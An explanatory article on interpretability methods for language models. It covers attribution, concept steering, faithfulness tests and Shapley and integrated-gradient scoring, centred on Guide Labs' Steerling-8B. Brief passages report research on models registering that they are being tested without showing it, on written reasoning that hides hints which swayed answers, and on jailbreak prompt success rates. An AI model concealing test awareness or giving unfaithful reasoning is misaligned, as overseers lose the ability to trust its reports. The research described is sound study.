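# Tracing a language model's output to its input, concepts and training data, and steering it through concepts

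## What is traced and what is changed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, using billions of learned numbers for each piece. Researchers trace a model's output to the words of the prompt, the concepts that the network represents internally, and the texts its developers trained it on. This tracing is called *attribution*, and it assigns the output to particular prompt words, concepts or training texts, with a score for each. Researchers can also change the text without retraining the model, by changing the internal values that stand for a concept while the model is writing, which is called *steering*.

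The American company Guide Labs released the language model Steerling-8B in February 2026. The company's technical report on the model, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), contains a small example of all three tracings. The prompt was a question about whether to put all one's savings into one stock. The model's answer was that the choice is not easy, followed by a list of considerations including risk and diversification.

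Guide Labs scored how much each word of the question mattered for one passage of that answer and shaded the prompt accordingly. The concepts that most influenced the passage were "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Risk and Danger", with scores between 0.011 and 0.017, followed by "Retail Speculative Trading" at 0.0094. Next were two concepts unrelated to finance, "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address", presumably because the answer is a numbered list that uses "you". A search for training texts similar to the passage returned three extracts about risk or investing, each with a similarity of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. One of them concerns a person with $500,000 locked up in stocks.

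A training text can resemble an answer without having had any effect on it. The early publicity blurred this distinction between resemblance and influence. In its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs offered to trace text to the training data that "drove the output", and Çelebi (2026), reporting the release, wrote of full traceability to specific origins in the training data. The company's researchers were later more careful. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the August version of the technical report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define this tracing as similarity and make no claim of influence.

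### From text to scores

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. For each position in a text, the network computes a list of numbers and revises it layer by layer, using information from the other positions it has access to. The list from the last layer is the *hidden state* at that position, and the model predicts a token from it.

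The final step is simple arithmetic. The *output head* is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the hidden state. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's row, number by number, and adds up the products. The result, a dot product, is the token's *logit*. With h for the hidden state and W_y for the row of token y:

logit of y = h · W_y

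Real hidden states hold thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 1) and the row for the token "risk" is (1.5, 0.5). The logit of "risk" is then 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. To get probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The table shows the results for a vocabulary of three invented tokens, first with the hidden state (2, 1) and then with (3, 1).

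| Token | Row in output head | Logit at (2, 1) | Probability | Logit at (3, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 61.8% | 5.0 | 73.1% |
| stock | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 37.5% | 4.0 | 26.9% |
| fish | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 0.7% | −2.0 | under 0.1% |

### Concepts as directions

Madsen and colleagues define a *concept* as a variable inside the model that takes part in computing the output, paired with a description for human readers. Their descriptions consist of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a set of characteristic words. Concepts can be as broad as sports or as narrow as the counting of ranked-choice ballots, and they can concern style, such as sarcasm or a formal tone. Something counts as a concept if a person with the right background could tell whether it is present in a text.

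The usual way to connect tracing and steering is to treat a concept as a direction in the hidden state. In the invented example, let the direction (1, 0) stand for financial risk. The hidden state (2, 1) then contains two units of financial risk, which contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3.0 of the 3.5 points in the logit of "risk". Calculating this contribution is a simple case of concept attribution. Steering instead changes how much of the concept is present. Adding one more unit moves the hidden state to (3, 1) and raises the probability of "risk" from 62% to 73%.

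The added unit changes the three logits by 1.5, 1 and −1, whatever the hidden state was. These changes also rank the vocabulary by how much the direction raises or lowers each token's logit, which roughly indicates what the direction stands for. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* uses this ranking in a matching game that shows readers the top-ranked tokens for five concepts.

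Two features of real models complicate this. Steerling-8B has about 135,000 concept directions, many times the number of values in its hidden state, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and adding one usually adds a little of some others. More seriously, only the output head is restricted to multiplying and adding, so a unit of "financial risk" added at an early layer may have become something else by the time it reaches the output head.

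Researchers disagree about how far directions can be trusted. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal values, that adding two directions combines their concepts, and that a longer step in one direction strengthens that concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accepts as evidence for it that adding directions steers models and that simple linear classifiers read concepts out of hidden states. He then gives two counterexamples from common language models. He trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two directions that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one.

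Hewitt optimised these directions to behave this way, so they do not show that ordinary concept directions do the same. He accepts that some directions may be truly linear. But his results show that linearity cannot be taken for granted, including in Steerling-8B. Its design guarantees simple addition just before the output head, but its developers steer it by adding concept directions in earlier layers, where there is no such guarantee.

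### Writing left to right and filling in masks

Most language models are trained to predict each token in a text from the tokens before it, and they generate text by appending one token at a time. When trained on the sentence "Alice likes ice cream", such a model predicts "likes" from "Alice" alone.

A *masked diffusion model* learns to restore tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token, using the visible tokens on either side. For example, it can predict a masked "likes" from "Alice" before it and "ice cream" after it. The share of masked tokens varies from almost none to almost all, and only the masked positions count towards the training score. Guide Labs' *Causal Diffusion Language Models* contrasts left-to-right models, which add one token at a time, with diffusion models, which can update several tokens jointly.

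Steerling-8B is a compromise between the two. It divides text into blocks of 64 tokens, and each position has access to every position in its own block and in earlier blocks, but not in later ones. For its benchmark tests, Guide Labs started each block as 64 masks and had the model repeatedly fill in the position where its confidence was highest until no masks were left. The model can therefore fill in a word near the end of a block before the words that precede it. Madsen and colleagues consider this a good fit for concepts, which tend to span a phrase, because the model can place a strengthened concept wherever it fits in the block.

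To trace an output to the prompt, an analyst can replace a prompt word with the mask token and compare the outputs. The model learned during training that the mask means "no information at this position", so the masked prompt still resembles inputs it was trained on.

### Observing and intervening

There are two ways to study these internal quantities, and they support different conclusions. The first is to observe them, often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

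Extending the two-number example shows why. Suppose the hidden state has a third number that records whether the prompt is in English, and every row of the output head has a zero in the third place. A probe that reads the third number would always be right, but changing that number just before the output head would not change any logit.

The other way is to intervene, which means changing something and running the model again. An analyst can change the input, for example by masking a word in the prompt, or change an internal variable. In the first public version of Guide Labs' *Steerling* software, a user intervenes on a concept by giving its identification number and a strength. Positive values amplify the concept and negative values suppress it.

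In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) demonstrate steering through concepts on the company's chat platform. Asked about the fauna of Africa, the model wrote about land animals. When they amplified the concept "Marine Sea Life" and asked again, it wrote about fish. They concede that rewording the prompt could often achieve the same result, and they see more use in suppressing concepts. When they asked for a description of a computer scientist, the model described a man. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, which is a little odd because the concept's name doesn't refer to gender. These are single demonstrations chosen by the seller, so they show that the intervention can have an effect but not how often it has the intended one.

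### Finished models and built-in structure

Nobody assigns directions to concepts in an ordinary language model, so researchers have to look for the directions after training, with probes and similar tools. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls the results partial and often unreliable. Madsen and colleagues argue at greater length that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing in it pushes a model to develop parts that match human ideas. They add that two models with the same accuracy can work quite differently inside. An accurate explanation of one of them may therefore describe an accident of its training run.

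Guide Labs chose the concepts before training its model. It labelled the training texts with them and placed a *concept layer* just before the output head. This layer rewrites each hidden state as a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. Each concept's direction is therefore a parameter of the model, and nobody has to estimate it after training. Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures that five conditions hold. These conditions cover how the attributed variables behave and how well their descriptions fit.

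The claim that ordinary training leaves no usable structure is open to challenge. Guide Labs inspected random neuron directions in a standard model and found no clear pattern. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons of finished models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe internal values in writing and another to recover the values from the description. They acknowledge that nothing in this training directly rewards faithful descriptions. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed signs that the model had registered that it was being tested,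 which the model's own text did not show. Methods of this kind also have the practical advantage of working on existing models.

Building the structure in means training a new model, which may be weaker than one without it. To measure the difference, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. The concept layer made the models worse by a small amount that stayed constant with scale. This is encouraging, but at 10 million parameters the concept layer makes up about 89% of the model. That handicaps the smallest models and may make the trend look better than it is.

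At Steerling-8B's size, the concept layer's share is about 4%. The rest is an ordinary opaque network, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In the savings example, the concept layer shows how much "Risk and Danger" contributed to the answer, but not the steps by which the earlier layers made that concept active.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs is a startup in San Francisco, founded by Julius Adebayo, its chief executive, and Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, its chief science officer. It described an 8-billion-parameter concept model in December 2025 and released Steerling-8B on 23 February 2026. The technical report followed on 11 June, and a revised version appeared on arXiv in August.

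The model has about 8 billion parameters. It has 33,732 known concepts, which Guide Labs named and labelled before training, and 101,196 unknown concepts, which are variables the model learned without labels. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens in two stages. The first stage used 1.2 trillion tokens of mostly web text and ran on 320 graphics processors for about three weeks. The second used 150 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics and code.

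This model is small by current standards, and its performance is modest. It averages 51.6% on seven common benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). All three were trained with at least twice as much compute, and OLMo 2 with about four times as much. They also differ from it in data and design, so this comparison can't show how much the concept layer reduces performance at this size.

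Guide Labs published the weights of the base model, which continues text but was not trained to follow instructions. According to the documentation for a later version of the package, Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software runs the model and includes notebooks for tracing outputs to prompt words and concepts. It does not include training code or directly support tracing outputs to training data. The code has an open-source licence. The weights are for research and evaluation, and the company was still reviewing what the licences of its training data allow.

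The savings answer came from a different version of the model, which Guide Labs tuned to follow instructions. In June 2026 the company offered that version by invitation on its Clarity platform, which showed concepts and similar training texts but did not yet trace answers to the prompt. Outsiders can test concept and prompt tracing on the base model, but they cannot reproduce the savings example from the published files.

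## What makes an attribution faithful

In the savings example, "Risk and Danger" is a believable reason for a cautious answer about putting everything into one stock. An attribution that readers find believable is *plausible*. An attribution is *faithful* only if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the thing it names. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction and argued that researchers need human judgement to evaluate plausibility but not faithfulness.

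Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two in three language models that had to judge how one sentence bears on another. The overlap between the words an attribution picked out and the words people had marked as reasons had almost no correlation with the paper's measure of faithfulness (below 0.04 in absolute value), although about 400 examples per model were too few to rule out a weak one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can hide from users a model's reliance on a spurious correlation or on evidence that does not support its answer.

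### Five conditions

Guide Labs divides faithfulness into five conditions. To apply them, an analyst first has to choose a set of interventions, an error tolerance and a minimum coverage.

1. *Nativeness*: the variable that the attribution names takes part in computing the output.
2. *Agreement*: the score predicts how much an intervention will change the logit, to within the tolerance, before anyone runs the intervention.
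3. *Validity*: the model's training prepared it for that kind of intervention.
4. *Interpretation*: the human description of the variable is accurate.
5. *Coverage*: the named variables together account for at least the minimum share of the prediction, and the attribution reports the remainder.

The first three criteria concern the numbers, and the last two concern what the numbers mean. An attribution can meet one group and fail the other. Suppose a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender (leakage). Its score may perfectly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader who trusts the label will misunderstand what changed.

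Agreement is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose an attribution gives a prompt word a score of 1.2, meaning that masking the word should lower the logit of the model's chosen token by 1.2. The analyst masks the word and measures a drop of 1.0. The error is 0.2, so the attribution passes at a tolerance of 0.3 and fails at 0.1. If the other logits stay the same, the token's odds fall by a factor of 2.7 instead of the predicted 3.3.

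The definition does not specify a tolerance, and a loose one can let an uninformative attribution pass the test. In a long prompt, masking most words may change the logit by less than 0.3. An attribution that gives all of those words a score of zero would then pass at a tolerance of 0.3.

Guide Labs can set the tolerance to zero for edits inside the concept layer, because a concept's score is exactly its share of the logit. This holds only if the analyst keeps the remainder fixed. The model computes the remainder by subtracting the concept contributions from the original hidden state, so recomputing it after an edit would cancel the edit completely.

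Steerling-8B at first failed the validity condition for steering. When Guide Labs added concept directions to the model late in its first training stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The company links this problem to the rarer concepts. The model had not been trained with such additions, so Guide Labs included them in the second stage, in four short phases.

Coverage rose from 0.851 after the first stage to 0.876 after the second, and to 0.893 after the company tuned the model to follow instructions. These figures count known and unknown concepts together, so high coverage does not show that known concepts account for most of a prediction.

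### Information that is present but unused

A probe may read information in the hidden state that the model never uses. The nativeness condition does little to exclude such a probe, since every part of the hidden state takes part in the computation in some sense. The agreement condition excludes it, because removing the information will not change the output as predicted.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to give wrong answers about whether statements were true. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a few active features, they ranked 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than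 one would be expected by chance.

They then removed features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so garbled output does not explain the flips.

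Some of this contrast is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues selected the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a feature's closeness to the probe was a weak indication of the size of its effect.

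*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some middle-layer values affected the count even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the values at the objects' positions, but those values no longer affected the answer. A search that relies only on probes can therefore miss values that affect the output, as well as pick out values that don't.

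### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A chain of thought resembles an attribution, but Guide Labs counts it as a failure of agreement because ordinary training does not tie the written reasons to the computation. It is also harder to test than a score because it does not predict a particular change in a logit.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to tamper with it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists four common versions: cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing the beginning, and replacing the text with filler such as dots. If the answer stays the same when dots replace the reasoning, the model did not need the content of the reasoning. It may still have reached the answer for the reasons it gave, without needing to write them down.

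Another approach is to alter the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the change. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint towards a wrong answer had led one of 12 models to switch to that answer. It used three methods to check whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Searching for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Having a panel of language models judge the cases the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 separately judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

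The difference was largest for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people, where the panel method found 97% of the reasoning faithful and Claude found 54%. The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Young attributes the disagreement to the methods testing different things, namely whether the text mentions the hint and whether it presents the answer as depending on the hint. A faithfulness rate for written reasoning therefore means little unless the reader knows exactly how it was tested.

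*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses a simpler explanation that is easier to check. The model ends its answer with a list of the supplied sources that influenced it, and the researchers compare the list with each source's measured influence. Leaving out an influential source is an omission, and listing one that had no influence is a false attribution. The overall score is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model with 30% omissions and 10% false attributions would score 80%. This method gives a clear pass or fail for each source but ignores how much each one influenced the answer.

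Other researchers try to score the reasoning directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes measures of whether the written reasoning is sufficient, complete and necessary for the answer. In a check on two models whose order was known from other evidence, one necessity measure reversed that order. Such checks are themselves uncertain because there is no gold standard when nobody knows a model's underlying reasoning, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out.

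### Two causes that are each enough

Researchers can miss causes when they remove one part of a network at a time. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Removing just one rock changes nothing, because the other still breaks the bottle.

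The example also exposes a gap in the agreement condition, because which attribution counts as faithful depends on the interventions the analyst chooses. Two internal variables might together add 3 points to a logit, when either one alone would also add the full 3. An attribution that gives each variable a score of zero correctly predicts the effect of removing either one, so it passes both single-removal tests at any tolerance. But removing both variables lowers the logit by 3. An attribution that gives each variable 1.5 predicts this joint effect correctly but fails both single-removal tests.

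Real models compensate for missing parts in a similar way. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are components that move information between positions, help produce that name. With all heads working, the logit of the right name is 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Removing the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

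*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this account. It reports that seven heads counteract the main ones in the intact model on the same task, so some of the apparent repair is opposition that existed before the ablation. Under either explanation, the figure of 0.28 understates the three main heads' direct contribution.

Mueller recommends adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the invented example, adding either variable when both are missing raises the logit by 3, which shows that each is sufficient. Gong and colleagues first remove the main heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters. Their method ranked a known backup head above another head in 94% of comparisons, against 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Testing every combination of components is impractical, because even 20 components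 have more than a million combinations.

It is less clear how often simultaneous causes like those in the rock-throwing example arise in large models. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated a case, and he noted that effects in neural networks often add up. In Steerling-8B's concept layer they add up by design, but the model's choice of word can still have redundant causes. Suppose "risk" leads "stock" by 2 points and two concepts each contribute 1.5 points to that lead. Removing either concept alone leaves "risk" ahead by 0.5, but removing both puts "stock" ahead by 1.

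### Different ways of removing a word

The result of a faithfulness test also depends on how the analyst removes parts of the input. Basu and Chakraborty illustrate this with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text, the score is 0.50. An attribution picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". When they delete the other words, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve 79% of the difference between 0.50 and 0.78. When they replace the other words with words from unrelated examples, the score is 0.61, so the two words preserve only 39%.

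They also compare each attribution with 50 random selections of the same number of words. In the movie example, the attribution beats 92% of the random selections under deletion and 68% under replacement. In one test of a Llama 3.2 model, switching from deletion to replacement lowered the figure from 86% to 43%, which is worse than random selection. Across the English tests with deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random. Guide Labs' five conditions don't include a comparison with random selection. Such a comparison would also expose the attribution that passes by scoring everything near zero.

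The validity condition favours the removal method that was used in the model's training. For Steerling-8B that is masking, and Guide Labs continued to mask prompt words while tuning the model to follow instructions. Masking therefore avoids giving the model unfamiliar input, but it does not always remove a word's information. The model can predict a masked word from its neighbours, so masking "cream" after "ice" may have very little effect even if the answer is about ice cream.

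### From one token to a long answer

An attribution can meet all five conditions for the logit of a single token and still leave most of an answer unexplained. Even the choice of that token also depends on the logits of other tokens. In the earlier two-number example, adding one unit of financial risk raised both logits, so the lead of "risk" over "stock" grew by only 0.5.

Guide Labs scores a concept for a passage by adding up its contributions to the tokens the model wrote. This sum can be exact for the existing text without predicting what the model would write with the concept suppressed, because each token affects the ones that follow. Suppressing the concept during generation might change an early word and, as a result, the rest of the passage.

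*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing influence through the generated text as well as directly from the prompt. On two question-answering datasets, the method did better than direct attribution in all 40 tests, by 11% on average. The tests measured how the output responded to changes in the prompt, so they support using the method to trace prompt words but do not cover concepts.

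Another option is to test whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) keeps only the sentences an attribution selects and checks how much of the original answer the model can still produce, then removes those sentences and checks again. If the selection is faithful, the answer should survive the first test but not the second. However, a model can often write a plausible answer from what it learned in training, even after the selected sentences are removed. For a biography of a well-known person, either the prompt or the training may be enough, so an unchanged answer does not show that the model did not use the prompt.

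## Tracing an output to the words of the prompt

### Removing one word at a time

The simplest way to score a prompt word is to take it out, run the model again and see how far the logit of the output token falls. For a prompt x, an output token y and a prompt token i:

removal score of i = logit of y given x − logit of y given x without i

Guide Labs uses this difference to define attribution to the input. The score is positive if the token raised the logit of y and negative if the token lowered it. The savings question has ten tokens, counting the question mark, so eleven runs are enough to score them all, one on the full question and one for each missing token.

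As in the rock-throwing example, removal scores fail when either of two causes is enough to produce the effect. Suppose a prompt contains both "shares" and "stocks", and the logit of "risk" is 4 if either word is present and 0 if neither is. Removing one word leaves the logit at 4, so each word scores 0, even though removing both would lower the logit to 0.

### Shapley values

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for cooperative games, deals with this by averaging. It adds the prompt words one by one in every possible order, notes how much each word changes the logit when it arrives, and takes the mean over all orders. *Genshin* (2024), which scores words for sentiment and spam classifiers, gives the usual formula. For word i among n words:

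φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum is over every set S of words that excludes i. Here |S| is the number of words in S, and f(S) is the logit when the prompt contains only the words in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

The words "shares" and "stocks" can be added in two orders. Whichever is added first raises the logit from 0 to 4, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2. The two values add up to 4, the effect of removing both words, but neither matches the effect of removing just one, which is 0.

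The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion, so *TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates the values from a random sample of subsets. *llmSHAP* (2025) argues that such sampling is unstable. It adds that a model that picks its tokens at random can answer the same prompt differently each time, which undermines the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values. It proposes deterministic variants to restore these guarantees.

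### Integrated gradients

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The *gradient* of the logit tells how fast the logit changes as those numbers change slightly. It is cheap to compute, but people usually want to know what happens when a word disappears, which is a large change. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a stand-in for the word to the word itself. With x′ for the prompt made of stand-ins:

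IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ [gradient of the logit with respect to x_i, at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

In this standard version, all the words move together as t goes from 0 to 1. The scores then add up to the logit for the real prompt minus the logit for the stand-ins, a property called *completeness*.

To apply this to the example, we also have to define the logit for words that are only partly present. Let a and b be how present the two words are, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and let the logit be 4(a + b − ab). This equals 4 if either word is fully present and 0 if both are absent. When a and b both equal t, the gradient with respect to either is 4(1 − t). Its average as t goes from 0 to 1 is 2, so each word scores 2, the same as its Shapley value.

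*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies the method to a small masked diffusion model. Aswal and Hudelot mask the entire prompt at once and keep the generated tokens fixed, so the scores add up to the prompt's total effect on that text. In one example, which they picked because it was clean, the task was to decide whether "channel" meant the same thing in two sentences. The two occurrences of "channel" and the other content words of both sentences got the highest scores. "France" counted against the model's answer of yes in the earliest layers and in favour of it from the middle layers on.

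### What stands in for a missing word

All three methods compare the real prompt with one in which something else replaces the word, so the score depends on the replacement. Suppose the logit of "risk" is 3.5 with "savings" in the prompt and 3.0 with an uninformative replacement. The removal score is then 0.5. If the model treats the replacement like the word "debts", the logit might be 4.1, and the score would be −0.6.

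For images, a black picture is a natural stand-in because it contains no information. The obvious equivalent for text is an embedding of zeros, but *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) notes that this could lie very close to the embedding of a real word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in its integrated gradients and suspected that the zero vector was the cause. Padding tokens, which fill unused space in an input, have a similar problem. The model isn't trained to treat them as replacements for words, so their embeddings may be close to those of some words and far from those of others.

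Guide Labs argues that the mask avoids this problem because Steerling-8B learned what the mask means in training. Each block of training text had its own random share of masked tokens, so a nearly complete block was often followed by a mostly masked one. A prompt with one masked word, followed by an unwritten answer, looks much like that training text.

Experiments also give some support for using the mask rather than padding. Enguehard tested integrated gradients on three small models that were trained with masks and judged the sentiment of reviews. The method did much better with the mask than with padding. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured how close the model's output was to zero when the input was all stand-ins, since a neutral input should favour no answer. With 50 tokens, the output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding. With a single token, it was almost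 the same for both, at 1.36 and 1.40, so the mask was not neutral in very short inputs.

### The formula for Steerling-8B

Guide Labs uses integrated gradients with the mask as the stand-in. Its formula replaces the integral with a sum of S steps:

φ(i, y) = (1/S) Σ_{s=1..S} (T_i − T_mask) · [gradient of the logit of y at T⁽ˢ⁾]

T⁽ˢ⁾ = T_mask + (s/S)(T_i − T_mask)

Here T_i is the embedding of prompt token i and T_mask is the embedding of the mask. As written, the formula changes only token i's embedding. Enguehard had proposed the same path for earlier models, and showed that each word's unnormalised score then equals the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked, because adding up the slope along a path gives the change in output between its ends. With enough steps, the Steerling-8B score is therefore the removal score.

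If "stocks" stays fully present (b = 1), the gradient for "shares" is 4(1 − 1) = 0 all along the path, so this method also gives "shares" a score of zero.

| Method | "shares" | "stocks" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, both words moving together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, one word moving at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

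The one-at-a-time formula also takes more computation than removing each token directly. With 50 steps, scoring the ten-token savings question takes 500 gradient computations instead of eleven ordinary runs. Using fewer steps makes the result less accurate. If the logit rises along the path as 4t², the true difference is 4, but the formula gives 5 with four steps and 4.08 with fifty. Because the formula is equivalent to removal apart from this numerical error, its scores do predict the effect of masking any single token, to within that error.

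Only the two ends of the path are states the model was trained on, although Guide Labs describes the whole path that way. During training, each position held either a real token or the mask, never a blend such as 30% mask and 70% "savings". *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) had already raised this concern about blends, and its method keeps the intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words. But in Enguehard's tests with the mask, that method did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on almost every measure.

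For a formula that moves one word at a time, the blends between the mask and the word hardly matter. The exact total depends only on the two ends, which are both familiar to the model, so the blends can only affect the numerical error. They matter more when all words move together, because the gradients at the blends then determine how the total is divided among the words. Guide Labs' case for the mask is therefore sound, even though its description of the path is wrong. But the choice of stand-in may matter less for this formula than the company suggests, since Enguehard's one-at-a-time version did about equally well with padding.

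### Scoring a whole answer

Users usually want an explanation for a whole answer. One method keeps the answer fixed and measures how much less probable it becomes without certain prompt words. This can exaggerate a word's importance, because removing the word may change only the phrasing of the answer, which makes the original wording less probable even though the meaning is the same. Another method lets the model write a new answer and compares its meaning with that of the original. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that different attribution questions need different tests. For example, when a diffusion model answers "Paris", finding which prompt words explain the answer requires a different test from finding the stage of generation at which the model settled on it.

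*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) compares meanings. Its method, ConceptX, scores meaningful words in the prompt, which the paper calls concepts, though they are not variables inside the model. It picks out content words, such as nouns and verbs, that have many links in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between words. It then samples subsets of these words and either deletes the words outside each subset or replaces them, with a neutral alternative written by GPT-4o mini or with an antonym. Replacing them keeps the sentence grammatical.

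The model answers each altered prompt, and a separate embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. ConceptX measures each answer's similarity to a target as the cosine of the angle between their lists. A word's score is the average similarity when the prompt includes the word minus the average when it doesn't. The target can be the original answer, a reference text, or a single aspect such as "woman" or "harmful".

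This score resembles a Shapley value but can differ from it. Suppose a prompt has three words, and the value is 4 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is then 4/3, and the three add up to 4. If all subsets count equally, the average value is 4 for subsets that contain a given word and 3 for subsets that don't, so each word scores 1 and the scores add up to only 3.

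### Testing ConceptX against TokenSHAP

Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini. They kept only the highest-scoring words of each prompt, replaced the others with dots, and compared the new answer with the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP throughout, most clearly when more than half of the words remained. The test favours ConceptX somewhat, because it measures the same kind of similarity that ConceptX uses to assign its scores.

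Another test used 240 prompts, made by adding "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to instructions likely to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases, and TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this gap may arise because ConceptX ignores function words and so has fewer words to rank. A low rank is not always an error, because the gender word may not have affected the model's answer.

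Amara and colleagues also used the scores to edit prompts. They call this steering, although it changes the prompt rather than the model's internal values. In one experiment, they removed the top-scoring word from film reviews and measured how much the probability of the original sentiment changed. In the other, they removed the top-scoring word from 1,113 prompts designed to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B.

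| How the word was chosen | Sentiment change, Gemma | Sentiment change, Mistral | Successful attacks, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word removed | – | – | 46.3% |
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX with deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 | 24.2% |
| ConceptX with neutral replacement | 0.252 | 0.253 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o mini asked to name the word | 0.417 | 0.417 | 23.3% |

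TokenSHAP did better on Gemma. Amara and colleagues say this is because Gemma relies on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX leaves out. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the responsible word worked best in all three columns. Adding a reminder to the prompt to behave responsibly, without any attribution, reduced successful attacks further, to 22.3%.

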